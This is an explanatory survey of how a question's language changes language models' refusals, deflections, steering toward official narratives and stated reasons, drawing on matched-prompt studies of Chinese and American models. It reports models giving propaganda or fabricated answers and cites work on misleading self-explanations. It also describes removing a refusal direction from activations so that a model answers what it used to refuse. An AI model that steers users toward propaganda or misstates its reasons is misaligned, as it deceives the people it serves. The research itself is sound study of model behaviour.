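# How the language of a question changes a language model's refusals and the reasons it gives

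## Refusals, stated reasons and how the effect of language is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions and carry out written requests. The companies that build these models also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to make a weapon. Whether a model refuses depends on both the content of the request and the language it is written in. The same model can answer a request in English and refuse it in Chinese, or fail to detect a danger in Zulu that it would detect in English.

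Many comparisons group models by the country of the company that built them and report that Chinese or Russian models refuse questions that American models answer. Some of that difference may come from the languages used in the tests rather than from the companies. These two causes are hard to separate because several other things tend to change along with the language.

### Where a refusal comes from

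*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns a broad range of facts and patterns. In post-training, the developer trains it further to shape how it behaves. One common method has people rate the model's replies, then trains the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, with a chat window, web access and often a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a product built around the model GPT-5.

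A refusal can arise at any of these points. If most of the Chinese text about an event consists of official accounts, a model may have little else to draw on when someone asks about it in Chinese. Developers also deliberately remove some pretraining text. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes removing harmful knowledge before training starts, which leaves the model with less of it to reveal. In post-training, developers teach the model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests. This training may cover some languages less well than others, especially low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. A service filter is a check outside the model that blocks or replaces a reply in a particular app or interface, and the user may see only an error message.

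The location of a restriction determines who encounters it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a filter on the provider's servers affects only that provider's service, while a restriction in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is present in every copy of the model. The two can look the same to a user, and Liu and colleagues could not tell them apart in their experiments.

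Restrictions inside the weights do leave something that researchers can measure. While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, averages the activations for harmful prompts, averages them for harmless prompts, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction in that space, roughly "towards refusal". Scaled to length 1, call it v. The researcher can then remove that direction from any activation h while the model is working:

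h′ = h − α (h · v) v

Here h · v measures how far h points along v, and α sets the strength of the removal. In two dimensions, with h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 1, the new activation is (0, 4), so the part along v is gone and the rest is unchanged. If the model now answers requests that it used to refuse, the direction helped produce the refusals. Removing a direction is a better test than checking whether it separates two groups of prompts, because directions that do so are easy to find. Frank's classifiers separated food prompts from technology prompts as perfectly as they separated political prompts from harmless ones.

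The method can also show whether languages share one refusal mechanism. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) take a refusal direction from prompts in one language and remove it while the model answers in another. The results depend on the language the direction came from.

### Four kinds of reply

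A model can withhold help without openly refusing. In an invented example, a user asks why people in the town of Varnholm protested against a dam in 1998 and what the police did.

| Kind of reply | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | About 4,000 people marched because the reservoir would flood their farms. Police arrested sixty of them, and two people died. |
| Explicit refusal | I can't discuss this subject. |
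| Deflection | The region has a long and complex history. For reliable information, please contact the municipal archive. |
| Steering | A few people, misled by outsiders, disturbed public order. The authorities restored calm, and the dam has brought prosperity. |

In an explicit refusal, the model says that it will not or cannot help. In a deflection, it withholds help without saying so. In steering, it answers the question in the terms of an official narrative, and a reader who knows nothing of Varnholm could easily take this for a plain answer. Frank therefore scores steering separately from refusal, on a scale from 1 (neutral, established facts) to 5 (official talking points and denial of established facts). When Frank asked four models in Chinese about Tiananmen Square, one gave propaganda, one answered factually, one deflected and one fabricated its answer. The fabrication fits none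 of the rows above, and a simple count of refusals would miss both it and the propaganda.

Deflection causes the most trouble in practice because researchers do not agree on how to count it. Liu and colleagues code a bare pointer to official channels as a refusal, but a hedged reply that gives part of the help as a non-refusal. The human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to mark a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automated classifier counted replies that sent the user to support services as engagement with the request, although they did not comply with it. The paper reports this as a known fault of the classifier.

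The archive reply about Varnholm would probably count as a refusal under the first two schemes and as an answer under that classifier. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The problem is worse for comparisons between languages, because if a model refuses openly in one language and deflects in another, the coding rule alone can determine whether its refusal rate appears to fall.

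### The reasons a refusal gives

Two explicit refusals can still give different reasons. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a coding scheme for these reasons from linguistic research on how people refuse. In that research, the reason matters because it assigns responsibility. Speakers who say they are unable to comply take responsibility themselves, those who cite a rule assign it to an outside authority, and those who call the request wrong assign it to the person who asked.

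Li and colleagues collected 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories, from violent crime to defamation, and sent them to 12 models. They also did four repeat runs with models from this set in reasoning mode, where the model works through intermediate steps before it replies. In 2,461 of the 3,200 attempts, the reply did not deliver what the user had asked for. An automated judge, GPT-5.5, then labelled each of these replies with one stated reason.

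| Stated reason | What the reply offers as its ground | Typical wording | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request is harmful, improper or illegal | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." | 1,727 | 70.2% |
| Bare | Nothing | "I can't help with that." | 567 | 23.0% |
| Policy | The provider's rules or the model's programming | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | 148 | 6.0% |
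| Capacity | Missing tools, access, knowledge or feelings | "I do not have sufficient information" | 19 | 0.8% |

The coder first looks for the words that express the refusal, such as "I cannot", and then for any clause that explains it. The coder ignores set phrases like "As an AI language model" because they give no reason by themselves. If no clause explains the refusal, the coder labels the reply "bare". If several do, the coder classifies the reply by the one nearest the refusal words, or by the first one if the reply contains no refusal words.

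Two features of this scheme matter when it is applied to languages other than English. A reply that cites both company guidelines and the law gets only one label, which depends on word order, and word order differs between languages. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem with a category for refusals that cite both harm and inability. The ethics label also covers both refusals that cite a statute and refusals that call the request cruel, so the 70% figure cannot show how often models appeal to law, which matters for studying whether national law shapes refusals.

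The share of refusals that gave ethical reasons was 70% overall, but it varied widely between models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, Llama-3.1-8B in 77% and Llama-3.1-70B in 68%, and each mostly repeated one stock sentence. These three older models account for 390 of the 567 refusals that gave no reason. Without them, the share giving ethical reasons rises to 84% and the share giving no reason drops to 9%. On these prompts, two American models differed from each other far more than one of them differed from a Chinese model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals and GPT-4o in 8%, while Qwen3-8B, one of the panel's models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave them in 87%.

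These results almost certainly describe English alone. Of the 200 prompts, 68 come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real user conversations from which Li and colleagues took only English ones. The other 132 are base prompts from SORRY-Bench, a standard set of unsafe requests, and every example in the paper is in English. Li and colleagues did not vary the language, so their shares give a baseline for English but do not show whether Qwen3-8B would moralise as much in Chinese.

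### Matched prompts and what they hold fixed

Testing whether one feature of a prompt changes refusals requires matched prompts, which are identical except for that feature. Liu and colleagues use 72 political prompts for each of three settings, changing only the city names and the words for the government. One prompt is a request for help with a lawful, peaceful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan over the Chinese government's new minimum-wage policy. A second version moves the strike to Lyon and Marseille and names the French government, and a third moves it to the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. If a model refuses the Guangzhou version more often than the Lyon version, the wording of the task cannot be the cause. The invented towns show whether merely mentioning a place has any effect.

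That experiment varies the country and keeps the language fixed. An experiment on language does the reverse, and translates the request while everything else stays put. People easily confuse the language with three other features of a test, so each of the four needs its own name:

- The query language is the language in which the user writes the request.
- The subject country is the country the request is about.
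- The developer origin is the country where the company that built the model has its headquarters.
- The service is the app or interface through which the request reaches the model.

A user can write in French to a Chinese-made model about a strike in Canada, through an American website. In everyday use, though, the language, model, topic and website are correlated. Someone who writes in Chinese is more likely to ask about China and to use a Chinese app.

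The service used to reach a model is the easiest factor to overlook. Li and colleagues sent their prompts through OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives access to many companies' models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, the provider blocked 9.5% of the prompts before any reply appeared, but it blocked none for the Llama and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Li and colleagues excluded these blocks when they calculated the shares of stated reasons, whereas Liu and colleagues counted such blocks as refusals. A study that tests one model in its maker's app and another from downloaded weights is therefore comparing services as well as models. A model's settings can also affect the results. When Li and colleagues switched on reasoning mode in Qwen3-32B, its share of bare refusals fell from 18% to 9% with the same prompts and languages.

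Developer origin poses a different difficulty because researchers cannot vary it in an experiment. They can ask the same model the same question in two languages, but they cannot have the same model built by a company in another country. Instead, they have to compare a handful of companies that differ in many ways at once. Chinese and American companies differ in their training data, model designs and post-training choices, as well as in the laws they work under, including China's rules for AI services.

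Suppose now that a tester puts 100 questions to a Chinese model in Chinese and the same 100 to an American model in English, and counts 40 refusals against 10. It is tempting to conclude that Chinese models are stricter. But at least three quite different situations would produce those two numbers (all figures are invented):

| What is really going on | Chinese model, in Chinese | Chinese model, in English | American model, in Chinese | American model, in English |
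|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the language matters | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Only the developer matters | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the combination matters | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The tester has seen only the two outer columns, which are the same in every row. Write R for the number of refusals, with the model first and the language second. The gap the tester measured is then a sum of two parts:

R(Chinese, Chinese) − R(American, English) = [R(Chinese, Chinese) − R(Chinese, English)] + [R(Chinese, English) − R(American, English)]

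The first bracket is the effect of language within the Chinese model, and the second is the difference between the developers when both models answer in English. The test gives only their sum, 30. Asking the Chinese model in English would separate the two and identify the case where only the developer matters. It would not distinguish a pure language effect from an interaction, which here means an effect that appears only when a Chinese-made model is asked a question in Chinese. That requires also asking the American model in Chinese and comparing how much each model changes with the language. If only the combination matters, the difference between the two changes is (40 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 30. In the other two rows it is zero. A study therefore needs all four combinations of model and language, with the same questions in each.

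### Translation and automated judges

Even with all four cells filled, the prompts must still mean the same thing in both languages. A translator may pick a harsher word for "protest", make a casual question sound official, or produce a sentence no native speaker would write. The model may then react to the new wording, and the result will look like an effect of language. For one of their prompt sets, Liu and colleagues used professional translators and had native speakers review the results. They also added French, which is neither the dominant language of pretraining nor the language most tied to the political content, to see whether a change was specific to Chinese or would appear in any language other than English. These precautions reduce the problem but cannot eliminate it, since some words have no exact counterpart.

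Scoring is the other usual source of error. These studies produce thousands of replies, and researchers mostly use another language model, the automated judge, to label them. Mistakes that the judge makes equally in every language distort a comparison only a little, but mistakes that vary by language can make a model seem to behave differently across languages when it doesn't. If a model refuses 40% of requests in both English and Zulu, and the judge misses 5% of the English refusals but 25% of the Zulu ones, the study will report refusal rates of 38% in English and 30% in Zulu.

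LLM judges may be unreliable across languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models judge the same content in different languages and measured their consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The top scores, both from GPT-4o, were 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews work in which a model judge agreed very little with human raters on Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Even a judge that is consistent across languages can be systematically wrong, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out.

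The practical remedy is to check the judge against human readers in each language of the study. On 77 refusals that two people had also coded, Li and colleagues' judge chose the same stated reason 72 times. That is good agreement, but the refusals were replies to English prompts, so a study of Chinese or Zulu refusals would need its own check.

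## How the form of refusal and the stated reason change between English and Chinese

The most detailed evidence on how refusals differ between English and Chinese comes from Liu and colleagues. They wrote matched prompts that set the same request in China, a foreign country or an invented place, such as a strike in Guangzhou, Lyon or Riverton, and they also varied two other features of the request. They ran the experiment in English, then repeated it in Chinese on four models from Chinese companies: Doubao (ByteDance), DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) and Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI).

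### What the models refuse in English

Each request comes from "an ordinary citizen" and concerns one of 18 policies, such as a pension reform, new voter-ID requirements or rules for online speech. Three features vary:

- The subject country is China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.
- The citizen wants help either with organising other people, for instance in a petition, boycott or sit-in, or with researching and writing something alone. Liu and colleagues call this the request's collective-action potential, high in the first case and low in the second.
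- The citizen either supports or opposes the government's policy.

All combinations give 3 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 216 political requests. Every organising request specifies that the action is peaceful and lawful. Another 12 requests are non-political and ask for help with organising something like a blood drive or a community garden clean-up, or with writing about one alone.

In English, the four Chinese-made models explicitly refused 86.1% of the political requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign country and 28.5% of those about a fictional place. Naming China instead of a foreign country therefore raised the explicit refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. The rates for foreign and fictional places differed by only 4.5 points, and a statistical test ruled out a true difference of 10 points or more (p = 0.004), so the increase was specific to China and not an effect of place names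 in general.

| Explicit refusals in English | About China | About a foreign country | Effect of naming China (points) | Effect of organising others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +38 | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | +79 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +58 | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +74 | +19 |
| All four Chinese-made models | 86.1% | 24.0% | +62 | +27 |
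| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +23 | +15 |

Refusals differed widely between companies, which the averages don't show. Doubao refused foreign requests about five times as often as the other three models. DeepSeek refused nearly everything about China, whether the citizen wanted to organise people or write alone. The American models also refused almost nothing except requests about China, so models from both countries are sensitive to which country a request is about, though the Chinese models are far more so.

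On average, the Chinese-made models refused 59.7% of organising requests and 32.6% of solo ones, a difference of 27.1 points. Opposing the government rather than supporting it added 15.0 points. The four combinations show how the two features work together:

| Explicit refusals by the Chinese-made models, in English | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
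| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

A citizen who wanted to organise a lawful event in support of the government was refused more often than one who wanted to criticise it on their own. Liu and colleagues chose these features because earlier research had found that censors on Chinese social media more consistently removed posts that could bring people together than posts that merely criticised the government.

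It is less certain that the models refuse requests about political organising in particular. Organising raised refusals by about 8 points on the non-political requests, which leaves roughly 19 points for politics. This difference is statistically significant when the topics are the units of analysis (p = 0.037), but not when the four models are (p = 0.26). Four models are too few for a firm conclusion about Chinese-made models in general.

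### The same requests in Chinese

Liu and colleagues made the Chinese version by filling Chinese templates from the same grid of topics, places and stances. The effect of organising others was similar in both languages, at 29.2 points in Chinese and 27.1 in English. Opposing the government added 15.0 points in both.

The effect of naming China, by contrast, fell by 42.4 points, from about 62 to about 20. The share of answers to political requests that gave heavily qualified or partial help rose from 2.2% in English to 23.0% in Chinese.

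Liu and colleagues call these replies deflections and say they send users to official channels or hedge heavily. But they code a reply that only points users to official channels as a refusal, so the 23.0% consists of replies coded as partial help. A typical reply of this kind would give some general advice about petitions, surround it with warnings and leave out the plan the citizen asked for.

Someone who counts only explicit refusals will miss this change. Suppose a model receives 100 requests in each language. In English it refuses 80, half-helps with 2 and fully helps with 18. In Chinese it refuses 60, half-helps with 22 and fully helps with 18. The refusal count falls by 20, and Chinese looks like the more permissive language, yet the user gets full help equally often in both. (These numbers are invented.)

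Liu and colleagues checked how much this matters by counting partial help as a failure to help. The results for the Chinese-made models, taken from the paper's appendix, differ slightly from the figures in its main text:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Share of political answers giving partial help | 2.2% | 22.0% |
| Effect of naming China, explicit refusals only | +62.2 | +18.4 |
| Effect of naming China, partial help counted as not helping | about the same | +32.3 |
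| Effect of organising others, explicit refusals only | +27.1 | +29.9 |
| Effect of organising others, partial help counted as not helping | about the same | +26.9 |

Under the broader count, the effect of naming China rises from 18.4 to 32.3 points for requests in Chinese, and the difference between the languages shrinks from about 44 points to about 30. The move from refusal to partial help thus accounts for roughly a third of that difference. The other two thirds remain, so in Chinese these models do distinguish less sharply between requests about China and requests about other countries.

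That could happen because the models became more willing to help with requests about China, or because they became less willing to help with the others. Liu and colleagues report the size of the effect in Chinese but not the refusal rates behind it. Some arithmetic narrows the possibilities. Let d be the share of partial help for requests about a foreign country, and assume that fictional places get the same share. The two ways of counting differ only in how they treat partial help, so its share for requests about China must be d + 13.9. Across the three settings the average is 22.0%:

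(d + d + d + 13.9) / 3 = 22.0, which gives d ≈ 17.4

Partial help then makes up about 31% of the replies in Chinese to requests about China. At most about 69% can be explicit refusals, which is at least about 17 points lower than the 86% in English.

The figures do not show whether users get more help in Chinese. If the models still refused 24% of foreign requests, they would refuse about 42% of those about China and fully help with about a quarter. If they refused the full 69%, they would fully help with none of the requests about China. An auditor who saw only the fall in refusals could not tell which case was true.

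### How reliable the shift is

Two language models labelled each reply as full help, partial help or refusal. They were good at telling refusals from help, with a kappa of 0.93. People who coded a sample of 480 replies also found far more refusals when China was named (77.3%) than when a foreign country was named (21.6%).

The two reviewers rarely agreed on which replies gave partial help. Of the 3,436 replies in the main analyses, all to English prompts, one reviewer gave that label to 383 and the other to 30, and they agreed on only five. Liu and colleagues resolved the English disagreements with a further machine-assisted check against their coding rules, but they have not yet done this for the Chinese replies. Some of the tenfold increase in partial help, from 2.2% in English to 23.0% in Chinese, could therefore come from the coding, especially since the reviewers found this category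 the hardest.

The fall of 42 percentage points in explicit refusals is more certain. When Liu and colleagues resolved the English disagreements, the overall refusal rate rose from 42.9% to 45.8%, and the effect of naming China rose from 58.7 to 62.2 points. A similar correction to the Chinese results would be far too small to remove the fall, unless the reviewers made far more mistakes in Chinese.

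Liu and colleagues also ran no American model in Chinese on these requests, so it is unclear whether the shift is peculiar to Chinese-made models. They tested these requests only in English and Chinese, so they could not tell whether the move towards partial help would appear in any language other than English or only in Chinese. The French prompts and the professional translations belong to other parts of the study.

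### Evidence from other studies

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar change with different models and a different task. They tested nine vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, on photographs and names connected with politically sensitive subjects in China. Seven came from Chinese developers. The researchers collected 21,708 replies, half to English prompts and half to Chinese ones, and scored refusal and steering separately. Describing a column of tanks as a military parade, for example, counted as steering.

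| Replies to the same prompts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusals, all nine models | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Steering, all nine models | 5.9% | 16.0% |
| Explicit refusals, the two models from outside China | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Steering, the two models from outside China | 1.6% | 6.4% |

The models again refused slightly less often in Chinese than in English, but they steered nearly three times as often. The change also appeared in the two models from outside China, Mistral's Pixtral-12B and Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which partly fills the gap left by Liu and colleagues. The models steered in much the same way in both languages, mostly by replacing a sensitive description with a harmless one. Such replies are hard to find automatically. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of explicit refusals but only 4.6% of steered replies.

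Most of these prompts asked models to describe a picture, which they seldom refuse to do. When Yang and colleagues named the subject in text instead, the models refused 25.0% of the time and steered 36.5% of the time. Steering is also a matter of judgement, and three human experts agreed much less about it (0.39) than about refusal (0.97). Each of the two automated judges missed more than half of the replies that most of the experts labelled as steering, so the true steering rates are probably higher than those in the table. The comparison between languages holds as long as the judges missed steering about equally often in each.

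In both studies, models openly refused less often in Chinese but more often withheld information in a less visible way, through partial help in Liu and colleagues' study and through steering in the other. Frank also found that six of eight models that answered political questions factually in English refused or steered in Chinese.

Open refusals are not always less common in Chinese, however. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from 2024 to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in the other languages. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most in Arabic, not Chinese. These results do not contradict Liu and colleagues, because the models were older and asking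 who someone is is very different from asking for help with a petition, but they show that the pattern in one experiment may not hold for other models or tasks.

Noels and colleagues also sorted refusals by form. An error refusal is a technical message in place of a reply, a canned refusal repeats the same text for many different people, and a generated refusal is any other refusal. Error and canned refusals probably come from a service filter, while generated ones probably come from the model's own training. GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave canned refusals. For example, YandexGPT answered a Russian question about Hunter Biden by saying that many websites had information on the topic and linking to a search engine. Noels and colleagues counted this as a refusal, although YandexGPT did not openly decline to answer.

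### The reasons models give

All this evidence concerns the form of a reply. Much less is known about the reasons models give for refusing, and most of what is known comes from single examples.

Liu and colleagues quote Kimi's replies to two versions of a request for help with a lawful petition. When the petition was in Canada, Kimi offered "a practical framework" for organising it. When it was in China, Kimi replied that citizens have the right to express their opinions "in accordance with the law" and pointed to officially approved channels. The example shows how a model may justify a refusal about China, but it does not show that models appeal to law more often in Chinese, because the two requests differ only in country and not in language.

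Kimi's reply is also hard to classify by its reason. It mentions the law but doesn't say that the petition would break it, and the request had specified that the petition was lawful. A coder using Li and colleagues' scheme might label the reply an ethics refusal, because that category includes illegality, or a bare refusal, because no clause explains why Kimi withheld the help.

Other refusals give even less explanation. When Liu and colleagues asked Doubao, in Chinese, just to classify some political requests, it often replied with the stock sentence "I cannot provide an answer to this question." Noels and colleagues quote a reply in which DeepSeek declined to describe Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident and Nobel laureate, and added only that it was an AI assistant made to be "helpful and harmless". Both replies would count as bare refusals under Li and colleagues' scheme.

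To learn whether reasons change with language, researchers would have to send the same requests in two languages and code the reason in each refusal. No published study appears to have done so. The studies that come closest each lack something:

- Li and colleagues coded reasons in detail but did not vary the language.
- Yang and colleagues recorded whether each refusal cited inability, policy or a dispute with the question, or was vague. Their main results do not compare these reasons between languages.
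- Noels and colleagues compared six languages but coded the form of refusals, not the reasons.
- *Schützen* (2026) sorted replies in Bulgarian and German into ten patterns, including outright rejection, general information and admitted uncertainty.

The last of these, *Schützen*, comes nearest to a comparison of reasons outside English and Chinese. In both Bulgarian and German, harmless general information was the most common pattern, while the mix of other patterns differed. But *Schützen* adapted its questions to each country instead of translating them exactly. For instance, a question about visiting a former labour camp in China became one about German concentration camps in German and one about the Belene camp in Bulgarian. The automated labels matched human ones only 49.9% of the time for Bulgarian and 51.7% for German. Differences between the two languages could therefore come from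 the questions or from the labelling.

The opening words of a refusal can mislead a comparison between languages, because an apology may make a refusal sound more regretful without giving a reason for it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* lists the words that refusals typically begin with. Qwen2.5-7B usually opened with "I" in English and Chinese but with an apology in Korean, while Llama-3.1-8B still opened with "I" in Korean.

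The evidence that the form of a refusal changes with language is much stronger than the evidence that the stated reason does. Several studies measured the form of refusals on the same prompts in English and Chinese, but the evidence on reasons is limited to a few quotations, with no comparable counts.

### Whether a stated reason reveals the cause

Even good counts of stated reasons would not show why models refuse. A refusal that cites the law might come from training on legal texts, from a company's instructions to avoid a topic, or from a tendency to use legal phrases whenever a request looks sensitive.

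Comparing matched prompts can reveal part of the cause of a refusal without relying on the model's stated reason. Kimi helped with the Canadian petition but not the Chinese one, so the country made the difference. A stated legal reason could still be the real one, because Chinese and Canadian law differ. Refusals of solo requests are harder to explain this way, because a rule against unapproved gatherings does not apply to someone writing an opinion piece alone. The Chinese-made models still refused 41.7% of solo requests that criticised the government's policy.

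Liu and colleagues tested whether the models mistook these requests for attempts to organise people. They gave the four models the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify each one by whether it involved organising others. Three of the models, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, classified every request they received. They correctly labelled solo political requests as not involving organising in 617 of 648 cases, or 95.2%. Liu and colleagues describe these solo requests as criticism, but some of them support the government. The three models also correctly labelled organising requests in 647 of 648 cases, and all the non-political requests.

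These three models can evidently tell the two kinds of request apart. Liu and colleagues then checked how often each model had refused requests that it had itself labelled as non-mobilising:

| Model | Refused, out of those it labelled non-mobilising | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 15 of 191 | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 38 of 216 | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 74 of 211 | 35.1% |
| All three | 127 of 618 | 20.6% |

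If one of these models gave organising a protest as its reason for refusing such a request, that reason would conflict with the model's own classification. The test cannot show how often this happens, because Liu and colleagues did not code the reasons. The test also combines labels given in Chinese with refusals given in English, so the 20.6% is provisional and cannot be used to compare the two languages.

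Doubao, by contrast, refused to classify 61 of the 72 prompts that involved political organising in China, and only one of the other political prompts. It classified all the non-political ones, including those about organising in China. Its stock sentence did not reveal this pattern, which the researchers could see only by comparing many matched requests.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) made models refuse by pushing their internal activations in different directions. Some directions mostly produced refusals that cited the model's limitations, and others mostly produced refusals that gave no reason. This is another reason for caution, because the stated reason can depend on which direction produced the refusal, not just on the content of the request. Stated reasons may still carry some information about the process behind a refusal.

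*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation of its own answer helps other models predict what it will do. About 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two small models, were highly misleading, meaning that every model using them made the wrong prediction. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that explanations are less reliable where training gives a model an incentive to misstate its reasons. Refusals on political subjects could well be such a case.

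Researchers who study political censorship face the same difficulty, since a model can reply "I can't help with that" to a question about explosives or to one about a banned book. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats censorship as a subset of refusals and distinguishes it by the political sensitivity of the content, not the wording of the reply.

Researchers can test whether the stated reason contributes to a refusal by changing the fact that the refusal cites. If a model refuses to help with a petition on the grounds that it needs official approval, the researcher can add that the authorities have already approved it and send the request again, in both languages. If the model then helps, the stated reason probably played a part in the refusal. If it refuses again and gives a new reason, the first one probably did not matter much. Without such a test, finding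 that Chinese refusals mention the law more often than English ones would not show that the law caused them.

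## The case that training text in each language causes the difference

One explanation for these patterns is the text used in pretraining. A model learns to write Chinese mostly from Chinese text and English mostly from English text, and the two describe the same events differently. If censors have removed criticism of the Chinese government from much of the Chinese text, and much of what remains comes from state media, the model will describe the government more favorably in Chinese, whichever company built it.

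### How text shapes an answer

During pretraining, a model repeatedly reads the start of a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. The training process then adjusts the model's weights to make the word that did come next more probable. In symbols, it minimises the loss

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the word at position t and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the earlier words. Those earlier words reveal the language of the passage, so the model can learn different predictions for different languages.

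In the invented Varnholm example, suppose 90 of every 100 passages in the local language call the event a riot and 10 call it a protest, while in English 20 call it a riot and 80 a protest. If the model gives "riot" the probability q, its average loss on the local passages is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9. For the English passages, the best value is 0.2. A model that predicts both languages well will therefore call the event a riot far more often in the local language than in English. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, and the formula does not depend on where the company is based.

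If training text fully explains the difference, American models should show the same language gap as Chinese ones. The gap should be wide on subjects that a government controls and narrow on others, and it should grow with the amount of state text in a model's training data.

### Early comparisons

In *Red AI?*, Zhou and Zhang (2023) put 533 political questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in English and Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. They based most of the questions on the human rights reports that the American and Chinese governments publish about each other. They added 184 questions about natural science as a baseline, then compared the English and Chinese answers to each question by hand. A classifier also scored the tone of the political answers from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

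| Subject | Questions | Same content in both languages | Average tone in English | Average tone in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 184 | 85% | not reported | not reported |
| United States | 267 | 83% | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| China | 266 | 73% | −0.56 | −0.16 |

The Chinese and English answers differed about China but hardly at all about the United States, as the argument predicts. In 58 of the 73 inconsistent pairs about China, the Chinese answer was more favorable to the country. But the English answers were also much harsher about China than about the United States. Zhou and Zhang suspect that hostile English writing about China contributed to the gap along with Chinese censorship, which would mean the English answers are not a neutral baseline.

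Few of the differences were refusals. In 13 of the 73 pairs, GPT-3.5 answered in English but avoided the question in Chinese, usually indirectly. For example, one Chinese answer was closer to steering than to an explicit refusal. The question was whether the Chinese government had betrayed the working class when it evicted migrant workers from Beijing. GPT-3.5 agreed in English that it had, but in Chinese it said neither yes nor no and replied that the government aims to promote the country's development.

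In 2025, a developer known online as xlr8harder tested compliance with 50 requests critical of China. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with fewer of them in Chinese than in English. The test is small, but it covers an American model and measures whether the model helps at all. According to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*, xlr8harder's early work on criticism of governments in several languages later grew into SpeechMap, a public record of what models will and won't discuss.

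### State media in the training data

Neither comparison examined any training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a set of six studies published in Nature. They studied what they call state-coordinated media, which includes articles scripted by the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department and other material from state-controlled outlets.

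Companies rarely disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use to train models. They found about 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared five-word sequences with known state-coordinated articles. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection, roughly 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%, so state text is concentrated in the subjects where it could affect political answers.

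Much of this material comes from state outlets only indirectly. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that newspapers, apps and ordinary web pages repeat the same phrasing until it looks like part of the general information environment. A developer who blocked every state news site would therefore still collect some of this material.

Commercial developers might have filtered such text out, so the next study tested whether their models had memorised it. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, describes the method. The researchers chose 1,000 distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text, gave each model the first half of each phrase, and compared its continuation with the real ending. The score was the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length, and a score below 0.4 counted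 as memorised. For a 20-character ending, a model could be off by at most seven edits.

The original models completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for general web text. Newer models complete more, though part of the increase may be because the researchers told only those models to continue the text without commentary. Completing a phrase shows that a model has seen it, but doesn't show that the phrase affects what the model says about politics.

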